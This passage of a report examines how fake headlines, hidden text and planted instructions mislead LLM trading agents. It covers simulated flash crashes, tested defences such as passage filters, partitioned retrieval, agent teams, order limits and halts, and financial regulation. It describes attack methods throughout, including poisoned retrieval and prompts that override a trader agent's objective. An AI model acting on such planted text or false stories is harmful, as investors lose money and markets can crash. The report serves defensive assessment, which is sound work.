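The simulated market trades one share with a true value of $100 for an hour. Besides the agents, it contains value traders, who buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. For every dollar of difference, they trade 80 shares a second. Under steady selling, the price falls until they are buying as fast as everyone else is selling:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

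A sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes is 200 shares a second, for which the approximation gives a fall of $2.50. The simulation produced a fall of 2.6%, so the approximation works well for steady selling.

Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, the time the TradingAgents software took in its fastest configuration. If 14 in 15 of the 400 agents see the fake headline, they offer up to 112,000 shares for sale within about four minutes. The formula gives a fall of $5.83, but the simulated price fell by 9.6%. The difference probably comes from sales bunching together and from a rule that lets each sale move the price up to five times as far when the market is volatile.

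Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. With agents that trade like DeepSeek, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash with each of the three models. With 400 agents, the investors lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings, or about $1,560 on a $30,000 position, because they sold before the price recovered minutes later.

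Agents could also deepen a market fall without an attacker. Wang and Saxena simulated a large sale, like the one in the 2010 Flash Crash, that lowered the price by 9.2% on its own. DeepSeek tends to sell when a losing position keeps falling, and 400 agents with that tendency deepened the fall to 17.3%. Luna's agents did not deepen the fall, because Luna did not trade on price changes alone.

The next table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents under several controls. The automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sudden drop. The hard limits cap each position and stop an agent from trading after a 3% loss. Both controls run outside the model.

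| Controls | Fake headline | 2010-sized sale |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange's Limit Up-Limit Down rule did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. The rule keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds. The agents sold over several minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

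The effect of a limit also depends on what the agent does when it reaches the limit. The hard limits in the table make the agent stop trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced them with stop-loss orders that sold each position after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks cut the price by more than half, because each round of sales triggered the next.

### How far to trust the simulation

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends treating such simulations as a way to generate hypotheses about markets. The finding that a crash occurred in all runs with 400 agents applies to one artificial share and depends on four main assumptions.

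**Number of agents.** The simulated market resembles that of a thinly traded stock. In a market five times deeper, a crash took about 1,500 agents. Robinhood (2026) reports that more than 150,000 customers have opened agentic trading accounts since May, so 1,500 would be about 1% of them. But these agents would all have to hold the same stock, read the same headline and respond in a similar way, and no public data shows how often that happens. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026), a separate simulation, found that liquidity came under stress only when a large share of traders strongly imitated others, so a large number of agents may not be enough by itself to cause a crash.

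Three hundred agents with $30,000 each hold $9 million of one stock. If a typical account held $3,000 of it, about ten times as many agents would have to sell to reach that total. Each agent also sells its whole holding in a single order. When Wang and Saxena split each sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did every time.

The assumption about timing makes the largest difference at 400 agents. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, only 13% of runs with 400 agents crashed, compared with 97% of runs with 600. Agents that check the news once a day would spread their sales over a much longer period. Agents built to act within seconds could sell closer together than those in the simulation.

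The simulation could overstate or understate liquidity. Its value traders know that the share is worth $100 and never stop buying below that price. During a real hoax, buyers don't know whether the story is false, and some may withdraw until they do, which would deepen the fall. But a sharp drop in a real stock can also attract buyers whom the simulation leaves out. Doubling the number of value traders in the simulation prevented all crashes with 200 agents but none with 400.

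Replacing the table of measured habits with live calls to Luna gave the same crash rates, though in only 15 runs. There is therefore good evidence that agents selling their whole positions within a few minutes can crash a thin market, but much weaker evidence about how many real agents it would take.

The example fund can use the simulation to check its order limit. In the simulated stock, each share sold initially lowers the price by $0.0004. A $1 million order is 10,000 shares, so selling them all at once would lower the price by $4, or 4%, before any other agent reacted. The fund should therefore set a lower limit for thinly traded shares. For news that many other agents are likely to read, it should also repeat its loss calculation with a larger price move. If the price moves 9.6% instead of 5%, the expected loss per attempt rises from $4,200 to about $8,100, and the loss from one successful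 attack rises from $50,000 to $96,000.

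## Choosing controls and measuring what they cost

If the example fund lowers its order limit from $1 million to $250,000, it cuts the loss from one false story by three-quarters, but it also makes smaller trades on true stories. Most controls have a similar drawback, which applies every day, while the benefit comes only on days when somebody attacks. An assessor therefore has to test each control both with attacks and with genuine inputs alone.

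### Cleaning the text

The first control applied to a news story is code that deletes hidden text and replaces look-alike characters. It can stop the kinds of alteration Rizvani and colleagues tested, but not a false sentence written in ordinary, visible words.

Cleaning inputs can damage genuine text. If a feed includes Russian-language news, changing every Cyrillic "а" to a Latin one will make those stories hard to search. To avoid this, the firm can convert only words that mix two alphabets, or use the converted copy just for matching company names and give the model the original. Removing hidden text needs more care, because legitimate web pages also hide text, for example in the collapsed sections of a long report or in image descriptions for blind readers.

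A firm can measure the damage to its own feed by running the cleaning program on a month of stored news and listing every item it changes. If it changes 40 of 20,000 items, a person can read all 40 in an afternoon and decide which changes removed something useful. The firm should also keep the deleted text, since a hidden phrase about layoffs on a news page is good evidence of an attack.

### Checking the source

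Wang and Saxena propose that agents act only on claims that the company they describe has signed or filed, such as a filing in EDGAR, the SEC's public filing system. This would keep agents from acting on a stranger's post about an executive's arrest, but not on a false statement that enters through an official channel. Zhang and Stadie cite two examples of such statements. In May 2015 somebody filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon on EDGAR, and Avon's shares rose 20%. In September 2021 the distributor GlobeNewswire carried a false press release about Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, and Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story. A list of approved sources would probably have included both EDGAR and GlobeNewswire.

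The rule also blocks true news, because early reports usually lack the company's signature and a company has no reason to sign a report that exposes its own fraud. An agent following the rule would keep the shares until the company confirmed the fraud.

A less strict rule requires two sources that are actually independent, because an attacker can publish the same story in several places. Zhang and Stadie suggest counting near-identical articles as one source, but neither they nor Wang and Saxena tested such a rule, and nobody has measured how much genuine news it would block or delay. A fund can estimate the cost of waiting for a second source by taking true stories from its archive that moved a share price and recording how far the price moved between the first report and the second independent one. If the average move was 1%, waiting would cost about $10,000 on a $1 million order.

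### Filtering and partitioning search results

Microsoft and NVIDIA sell or publish software that screens retrieved passages for planted instructions, sensitive data and irrelevant material before a model uses the passages. Zhang and Stadie applied the same idea to false news. In their passage filter, the forecasting model judges each of the five retrieved passages separately, and the software removes any that the model labels as fabricated. The model then makes its forecast from the rest.

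The filter removed 99.7% of the false articles and cut the share of forecasts that reversed from 74% to 23%, about the same as with no false article present. It also removed 34% of the genuine passages, and 47% of the genuine articles with fresh news, which a forecaster needs most. Only 37% of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on remained so and kept the same direction. The filter removed only 35% of genuine articles with one altered detail. Those articles were also less persuasive, reversing 32% of opposed forecasts with or without the filter.

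Partitioned retrieval limits how much one article can change the final forecast. The software divides the archive into eight parts, makes one forecast from each part and reports the median. If seven forecasts are a 1% rise and the eighth, based on a false article, is a 6% fall, the average drops to a rise of about 0.1%, but the median stays at 1%.

However, the article does not always stay in one part. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, a single false article reached 14% of the forecasts, slightly more than the one in eight (12.5%) that the design should allow. This is probably because they assigned passages rather than whole articles to parts, and an article of 300 to 500 words fills two or three passages. A firm that copies the design should keep all of an article's passages in the same part, and ideally all of a publisher's articles.

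Zhang and Stadie also put the filter inside each of the eight parts. The table compares this combination with partitioning alone and with an undefended system that takes the median of eight forecasts from the whole archive. In the attacked runs, each system ran its own searches.

| Result | No defence | Partitioning | Partitioning and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, one false article | 20% | 15% | 11% |
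| Reversal, four versions of the story | 33% | 38% | 11% |
| Clean decisions that change | 9% (plain re-run) | 25% | 29% |
| Clean forecasts too small to act on | 62% | 70% | 76% |
| Genuine passages discarded | None | None | 39% |
| Model calls per forecast | 8 | 8 | 48 |

Even without a false article, about 9% of opposed forecasts reversed by chance, so the combination almost eliminated the effect of these attacks. Against one article, the gain was only nine percentage points, which could be chance because the comparison had only about 30 questions. Against four versions, the gain was 22 points. Partitioning alone gave no protection against the four versions because they landed in different parts. Enough altered copies also defeated the combination.

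With the defence, 29% of decisions changed, but a plain re-run changes 9%, so the defence accounts for the other 20 points. The changed decisions were not measurably less accurate, but many became too cautious to use. The share of forecasts large enough to act on fell from 38% to 24%, so a fund would lose more than a third of its usable forecasts. It would also pay for 48 model calls where a simple forecaster makes one, which is 4,800 calls a day for an assistant that answers 100 questions.

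The fund could reduce this cost by using the combination only for answers that the order agent will read. It can use both defences because it owns its document store. A system that searches the open web cannot divide the web into parts, so it can use only the filter.

### Stronger models

A better model is the simplest control to buy, but the evidence that it helps against false news is mixed. When Wang and Saxena replayed five of their most effective texts, the attack success rate was 65% for GPT-4o-mini, 44% for GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-5. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer models. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini mostly because it ignored claims that conflicted with the real figures in its context. It still acted on most invented events, which nothing in the context contradicted.

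GPT-5's response to a false report of an arrest depended on whether it already held the shares. It never acted on the report for the two shares it did not hold, but the report changed between 33% and 100% of its decisions for the three it did. Each result comes from a few runs, but a firm that tested the model only with an empty account could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

The unlabelled false stories described earlier changed between 46% and 72% of decisions by four models from three companies. These are not average rates, because Wang and Saxena had chosen the twelve stories for their effect on GPT-4o-mini. But the results show that an attacker doesn't need to know which company's model an agent uses.

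Newer models still have this weakness. All five 2026 models that Zhang and Stadie tested usually followed the false article. The four they tested on prediction markets had reversal rates between 73% and 77%.

Newer models do better when the context contains a reason to refuse. GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of the 130 unsupported requests in *The Follow-Up Effect*, where written rules and a fact sheet showed that the evidence was missing. A planted instruction also provides a reason to refuse because it conflicts with the operator's instructions, but a false report of a new event may not conflict with anything. A developer's published score for indirect prompt injection is therefore weak evidence of how well a model resists false news. The score is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts, since attack success rates can rise steeply with repeated attempts, as they did against Claude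 Opus 4.5.

Wang and Saxena estimate that frontier and reasoning models cost ten to a hundred times as much per call as the cheap models they tested, and that reasoning lengthens each decision by seconds to minutes.

### Teams of agents

Adding agents can help a great deal or not at all, depending on how they pass information. Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three kinds of team on eight stocks, using one text for each of their five techniques. In the linear team, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader. In the star-shaped team, three analysts separately study the company's business, price history and market sentiment, and an aggregator combines their reports for the trader. In the debate team, three analysts exchange views for two rounds before the trader decides.

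| Arrangement | Attack success rate | Rate against the team's own clean decision | Success of an invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Linear team | 28% | 31% | 12% |
| Star-shaped team | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Debate team | 74% | 84% | 100% |

The middle column matters because the main rate compares each team with the single agent's clean decision, so a team that rarely trades could look resistant without having detected anything.

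In every run, the false story still appeared in the output of at least one agent upstream of the trader. In the star-shaped team, the story reached the trader as one point among several in a cautious summary, and the trader usually declined to act. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until it looked like a shared conclusion.

Wang and Saxena report a false-positive rate of about zero for the star-shaped team, but this evidence has a serious gap because their clean runs contained no genuine report of a major event. A team that ignores a false report of an arrest may also ignore a true one. Only one of the eight stocks led to a trade without an attack, so the test also could not detect a small general reluctance to trade. A firm should test the team on real breaking news from its archive before it concludes that the team judges news well.

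*Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, found that the analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager in a trading team were all vulnerable to attack. It tested each role with a different kind of attack, using six large technology stocks. The analyst received poisoned data and planted instructions, the researcher faced a persuasive opponent, and the other attacks tried to replace the trader's objective and persuade the risk manager to abandon its rules. Prompt-based attacks also spread through the team. This is consistent with the more encouraging 9% result, because Wang and Saxena's attacker could only publish news. An aggregator can dilute a false story from one analyst, but it can't protect against an attacker who reaches the trader, because the trader acts after the aggregator.

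A team can also keep outsiders' text away from the agent that decides. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes STEWARD, a system of nine agents that traded US shares with simulated money at live prices from April to September 2026. Only two of the agents read raw news and filings. They fill in forms with fields such as the event, the shares affected and the likely impact, and ordinary code drops any reported event whose keywords and share symbols appear in neither the source material nor the previous record. The agent that chooses the positions reads the forms and a briefing, not the articles.

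Feng and colleagues tested this by adding planted text to the recorded inputs of ten mornings. The news agent excluded it in all 20 tests. When they gave the text directly to the agent that chooses positions, that agent followed none of the 30 attempts and identified 23 as planted. This is encouraging evidence about frontier models of 2026, but the 30 attempts used only three texts, all making extreme demands, such as putting 60% of the account in one fund or disabling its stop-losses. None was an ordinary false report, such as a false story about a factory closure. If a news agent accurately summarised such a story, it would pass the falsehood to the next agent in the form.

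On days without an attack, the separation did not appear to reduce returns much. When Feng and colleagues gave one model all the raw data for 20 mornings, its choices trailed the market by 1.35 percentage points over the next five days, while those of the team of models showed no significant loss. Twenty mornings are too few to rank the two designs by profit.

### Order limits tied to evidence

Controls on the trade order itself still work after the model has accepted a false story. Wang and Saxena propose limiting changes in a position according to the strength of the evidence. Code outside the model would give each news item a trust score from 0 to 1, based on the agent's market data, a check of the company's name and agreement between sources. A higher score would allow a larger change in the position. They have not measured how well this design works.

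In the example fund, a story with a score of 0.1 would allow an order of $100,000 instead of $1 million. A 5% move against the fund would then cost $5,000, not $50,000. The fund could send the remaining $900,000 once another source confirmed the story, but by then the price might be worse. If p is the share of such stories that are false, d the loss on a false one and g the price change while waiting for confirmation of a true one, the limit saves money on average when

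p × d > (1 − p) × g, or p > g / (g + d)

With d at 5% and g at 0.25%, the rule saves more than it costs only if more than 4.8% of the stories are false. If only one in 1,000 is false, the delay costs about $2,250 per story and the limit saves about $45. A fund that applied the rule to all its news would lose money on it. It should apply the rule to serious, unconfirmed reports from unfamiliar sources, where p is much higher, and accept the remaining cost to avoid a large loss. It also needs a daily limit for each company, or an attacker could use several false stories to trigger several small orders.

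Fixed limits are simpler. STEWARD's code rejects any purchase that would put more than 20% of the account in one position or more than 40% in one industry, as well as any purchase without a stop-loss or after a 3% loss that day. It also limits the planned loss on each trade:

number of shares ≤ 0.5% of the account / (purchase price − stop-loss price)

With $100,000 in the account, a share price of $50 and a stop-loss at $45, the limit is $500 / $5 = 100 shares. The order is for $5,000, however confident the model is. The loss can still exceed $500 if the price jumps past the stop-loss; if the next available price is $30, the account loses $2,000.

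STEWARD returned 5.0% over five months. A simulation of the positions its agents wanted, without the execution limits, returned 12.2%. The limits explain only part of the gap. Another part arose because 180 of 492 orders expired or were cancelled, and some stop-losses sold shares that later recovered. Feng and colleagues also tested the rules alone on prices from 2015 to 2026, with 50 random ways of choosing purchases. The rules reduced the largest fall in the account's value in all 50 cases, from a median of 37% to 28%, without reducing return relative to risk.

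A hard limit works only if it is set correctly. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has run in a paper account since August 2026. One of its strategy files capped a position's weight at 12, meaning 12%, but the software measured weights as fractions such as 0.2. Every possible position was below 12, so the cap did nothing until the agent's nightly review found the error. An assessor should test each limit by submitting an order that the limit should block.

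### Approval by a person

A person who approves each order can look for a second source before any money moves. AllPath gives some idea of the delay. For two and a half weeks, its operator had to approve every change that the agent's nightly review proposed to its trading strategies. The six decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, ranging from 11 minutes to more than three days. A delay of 8.8 hours would have outlasted both the AP and Emulex hoaxes, but it would also make an agent useless for trading on breaking news.

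The operator approved four of the six changes. He rejected the other two because he expected semiconductor prices to fall back, although both had passed every check in code. Over the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect without approval. The code checks rejected none of these 56 changes, but the operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, typically after eight days. A person can therefore catch questionable decisions that code cannot, but none of these cases was an attack, so they don't show how well a person would detect a false report.

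AllPath's approval screen shows the price that triggered the order, the current price and whether the market is open. These details help the operator reject an order that has gone out of date. To catch a false story, the operator would also need to see the original article and a list of independent outlets that have confirmed it.

Customer approval may not last as the number of orders grows. Robinhood (2026) opened its brokerage to customers' own agents in May and promised order previews "when appropriate". In September it introduced built-in agents for all of its roughly 29 million customers, who can choose models including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Robinhood turns approvals on by default for these agents, although Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026) describes them as opt-in. According to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off*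 (2026), customers will soon be able to let a built-in agent trade on its own.

Roberts reports that agents made nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform in late September, when just over 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts. That is about 200 a day per account. The figure may include requests that are not orders, but nobody could carefully review 200 orders a day. A firm that relies on approval should reserve it for large or unusual orders and use hard limits for the rest.

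### Separate accounts and automatic halts

A dedicated account caps the total loss. Robinhood's agents can trade only with the money customers put in such an account, and customers can also limit the size of each trade. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* points out that an agent could still use up the balance quickly.

The separation restricts trading but not access to information. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can read the account numbers, positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. A planted instruction might therefore lead the agent to disclose holdings it cannot sell. A customer can guard against this by not giving the same agent any tool that sends messages or posts online.

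Customers get a notification of every trade and can disconnect an agent with one tap, but someone has to see the notification first. Robinhood warns that agents may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". An automatic halt works without anyone watching. STEWARD's halt runs every 30 minutes without calling a model, and after a 3% daily loss it cancels planned purchases and sells everything. After a large fall in the account, AllPath's halt sends strategy changes back for human approval until a person resets it. Neither halt was triggered in live operation, but in the backtest of STEWARD's rules, the halt and the position limits accounted for most of the reduction in the largest falls.

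A halt based on losses would miss most of the attacks in this fund's loss estimate. Trading would stop only after the fund lost $1.5 million in a day, which is three per cent of $50 million. One successful attack costs $50,000, so it would take 30 in a day to trigger the halt. A limit on the number and total value of orders would act much sooner, and it would also catch attacks that make money.

Selling everything is also a risky response. In the simulated market described earlier, forced selling made crashes worse, while freezing new orders helped. An attacker who can alter prices might also trigger the sale. The halt should therefore freeze new orders, let a person decide whether to sell, and get its prices from a different supplier than the agent's.

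### Comparing defences at a fixed false-positive rate

A defence that blocks everything stops every attack, so a success rate means little without the false-positive rate beside it. The four models that Zhang and Stadie used to judge passages show why:

| Model as judge | False articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
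| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |

A firm that looked only at the middle column would choose one of the first three models. If it can lose at most 20% of genuine passages, only GLM-5.3 Flash qualifies. The other models might do better than GLM at that level, but their yes-or-no answers don't show whether they would. To find out, the tester should ask each model for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and choose a separate cut-off for each.

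Suppose the firm accepts a false-positive rate of 5%. The tester scores 1,000 genuine items and sets the cut-off to block the 50 most suspicious, then applies the same cut-off to the false items and measures how often the attack still changes the decision. Repeating this for each defence gives attack success rates that the firm can compare fairly. With 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is about 3.8% to 6.5%, so a small difference between two defences may not be real. The genuine items must include true reports of arrests, frauds and takeovers, because these look most like attacks. If the sample held only routine news, almost any filter would appear to block few genuine items.

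Wang and Saxena recommend testing several cut-offs and plotting the attack success rate against the false-positive rate. Their two reference points are the undefended agent, with a success rate of 61.7%, and the star-shaped team, with 9.5%, both with a false-positive rate of about zero. These figures come from different sets of stocks and texts, and the single agent's success rate on the team's set was 75%. By their own figures, a text filter that halved the success rate while blocking up to 5% of genuine news would be worse than the star-shaped team on both measures, although they suggest it would be an improvement.

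Teams, order limits and partitioned retrieval may reduce the influence of genuine news without blocking any item, so the tester has to count the genuine reports they discount. One way is to collect true reports that change the undefended system's decision and count how many no longer change it when the defence is in place. On a related measure, partitioned retrieval reduced the response to a new genuine article by about a third, which a count of blocked items would not have shown.

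The firm should test its chosen controls together. Suppose a filter misses 35% of false stories, and a team of agents working without the filter acts on 10% of them. If the two failures are unrelated, 3.5% of false stories would get past both controls. But the stories that pass the filter may be the ones that look most like real news, which may also make them more likely to persuade the team. In that case, up to 10% of false stories could still lead to a trade.

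## What supervisors require and where their rules stop

Few financial rules mention text that misleads a language model. The main exception is part of the EU's AI Act. Otherwise, a firm's duties depend on what it does with the model. A bank has to lend prudently, an adviser has to recommend suitable investments, and a broker has to block orders above its limits, whatever software they use. These duties can cover a manipulated model, but often only after it has caused harm. Hardly any of them require a firm to test how its model responds to false news.

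### US bank guidance since April 2026

From 2011 until this spring, US banks followed SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk management. Model risk management is how a bank lists, validates, monitors and governs the models it relies on. Examiners expected a bank to check the reasoning behind each model, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. They also expected "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes the old text's detailed provisions, including separate reporting lines for validators, annual policy reviews and a list of tasks for internal auditors.

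Three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13, keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge but gives banks more freedom in how they do them. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

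A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any system the guidance doesn't cover. A bank that uses a trading agent therefore has to choose controls and be able to defend them, but it has no official list of tests.

This boundary separates tools that do the same job. A bank might score the same news feed with FinBERT, which generates no text, and with a generative model such as GPT-5. The guidance probably covers FinBERT but not GPT-5, although hidden text misled both in the tests by Rizvani and colleagues. In Brackwater's loan application, a model copies debts into the form and code divides debt by earnings. The guidance covers neither, because the model is generative and the code does simple arithmetic. If the bank fed the ratio into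 a statistical model of default, the guidance would apply to that model and the quality of its inputs. A validator who traced the ratio back to the accounts could then find the missing loan from the founder.

The agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request for information as planned, and there was no public sign of it by early December.

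On 4 November the OCC, acting alone, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that deals mainly with generative and agentic systems. The term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order and, in the framework, includes what earlier law calls artificial intelligence. The framework's sixteen components include permitted use, human approval, testing, suppliers and audit. The OCC suggests rating a system by the consequences of a failure and the authority the bank has given it. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, the example fund's order agent would deserve more attention than its research assistant, even if both used the same model.

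Other parts of the framework match the tests closely. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that examiners may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface. Monitoring may cover rare but seriously harmful events as well as average performance, which would help with the forecasting attacks that left average accuracy almost unchanged. But the law firm also notes that the framework sets no requirements or expectations for banks. An examiner can ask how a bank tests its model with false news, but the framework doesn't require the bank to run such tests.

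*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. Three top federal regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026).

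Separate 2023 guidance on third parties covers data and tool suppliers. The agencies have proposed a new version and extended the public comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Delayed attacks like the one in TradeTrap make later checks on a supplier more important than its initial approval.

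### Lending and loan documents

A bank must lend safely whether a person or a language model reads the application. If a planted instruction hides Brackwater's $4 million founder's loan, the bank lends at a true ratio of 4.0, above its own limit of 3.5. Examiners can criticise that as poor underwriting even if no rule mentions AI.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants some protection against a false report. A US lender that refuses credit has to give its main reasons, although a company with revenue above $1 million must ask for them in writing. If a competitor's false story about a factory closure led the bank to refuse Brackwater, an honest explanation would mention the closure, and Brackwater could show that the factory is open. But applicants rarely ask why a bank approved a loan, so this duty won't reveal documents that manipulated the model in the applicant's favour.

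An applicant who manipulates the model may be committing a crime. Federal law makes it an offence to knowingly make a false statement to influence an insured bank's decision on a loan. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that this offence does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Accounts that understate Brackwater's total debt would be false, but describing the founder's loan as "founder support" in a note might not be. An instruction to AI tools to ignore the loan is not a statement of fact, so prosecutors would more naturally treat it as part of a scheme to defraud the bank, which is a separate offence.

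### Advice and customers' own agents

US investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has also required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Both duties apply when a firm uses a language model to produce recommendations. A firm that passed on unsuitable advice based on corrupted tool data, as in the tests by Wu and colleagues, could not escape responsibility just by blaming the tool. Its liability would depend largely on the care it had taken. A firm that had compared the tool's risk scores with a second supplier's would have a much better defence than one that had never checked them.

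The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body overseen by the SEC, does most of the supervision of brokers. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, covered agents for the first time. FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and reason in so many steps that the result is hard to trace. FINRA's later note, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, added that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A new employee at a broker might find it odd that only one unknown website has reported a chief executive's arrest. In the forecasting tests, models seldom expressed doubt about such a story.

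According to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the monitoring practices in FINRA's report include logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version a firm used and when, and having people review the results. Those logs would help an investigator find the article behind a bad trade if they also contained the text the agent retrieved. The report creates no new obligations, but brokers are still bound by FINRA's older requirement that they supervise their business.

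These duties are weakest when customers connect their own agents. A broker that only carries out the agent's orders may not have recommended anything, so Regulation Best Interest may not apply, and the agent's developer may not be registered as an adviser. The customer could then bear the whole loss from a false headline, as several brokers' terms already provide. A broker that supplies a built-in agent would find it harder to argue that it had no part in the recommendation.

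In June 2026 Foster and Sherman (2026) wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about agentic AI trading. They led a group of eight House Democrats, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). They asked what protections investors have and whether existing securities law is sufficient. They also asked about the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves, according to Foster's office in *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026). The letter contained 13 questions and set a deadline of 31 July. Two weeks after the deadline, the blogger elmerdata.ai found no public reply, as reported in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026).

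### The SEC's limits on orders

The strongest US rule for a trading agent is the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 without language models in mind. It applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give customers access through their connection. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's systems must block it if it would exceed the customer's credit limit, has a price or size outside the normal range, or looks like a duplicate. The broker has to control these checks itself, so a manipulated agent can't switch them off. When one broker passes orders to another, the one whose connection reaches the exchange is responsible for the checks.

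In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm without effective checks on its orders, sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million in the agency's first case under the market access rule.

The rule would limit an attack on the example fund but not prevent it. Suppose the fund's broker caps its purchases at $10 million a day. Ten false stories could still lead to ten purchases of $1 million each, and a 5% fall in prices would cost the fund $500,000, a fifth of the $2.5 million it could lose without a cap. The broker chooses the cap, and it has no reason to block a $1 million order, because the order looks the same whether the news behind it is true or false.

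### When false news is market manipulation

The person who plants a false story can also face prosecution. The main US provision is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibits schemes to defraud and false statements about material facts in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The person must also have meant to deceive or, in most courts, have been reckless about the truth. Jakob's press release about Emulex easily met this standard, but a journalist's good-faith report of it would not.

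It probably doesn't matter that a machine read the story if a person could have read it too. The SEC does not have to prove that anyone relied on a false statement, and an executive's arrest is important to a reasonable investor even if no investor saw the story. Private plaintiffs do have to prove reliance, so they might have more trouble when only an agent read the story, although the agent's owner could argue that using the agent amounts to relying on what it reads.

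An earlier securities case considered when tricking a computer counts as deception. In 2007 Oleksandr Dorozhko, a trader in Ukraine, made about $286,000 from options on a company's shares after allegedly hacking into a server to see its poor results before publication. A federal appeals court held in 2009 that lying about one's identity to get into a computer is deceptive under securities law, but it was unsure whether merely exploiting a weakness in the code would be deception or just theft. Instructions planted in a model's input raise a similar problem. An instruction that falsely claims to come from the fund's managers contains a lie about identity, while a meaningless string of characters that happens to change the model's output looks more like exploiting a weakness.

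Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, used a program that placed large orders and cancelled them within fractions of a second to create a false impression of demand. An appeals court upheld his fraud and spoofing convictions in 2017, even though only other software could have reacted so quickly. In 2012, Norway's Supreme Court acquitted two day traders who had worked out how a broker's trading program responded to small orders and profited from its responses. They had placed genuine orders and told no lies. Someone who learns a fund's trading habits and trades against them may therefore be acting lawfully, but this reasoning does not extend to publishing a false story to trigger those habits.

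English law is more explicit about machines. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system or device that responds to communications, with or without human involvement.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits people from spreading information that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about a financial instrument if they knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading. The UK kept the same rule after leaving the EU. A person can break it without trading or making a profit. Because the information only has to be likely to give such a signal, supervisors don't have to show that a particular agent changed its decision.

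Invisible text is a harder case because a hidden phrase on a news page, such as one about layoffs, can give a false signal to investors' software without misleading the investors who read the page. The EU rule on false signals spread "by any other means" seems wide enough to cover this, and the US ban on fraudulent schemes may be too. A company that reorders the true sentences in its annual report to get a better assessment from a model faces much less legal risk, provided that it hides nothing the law requires it to disclose.

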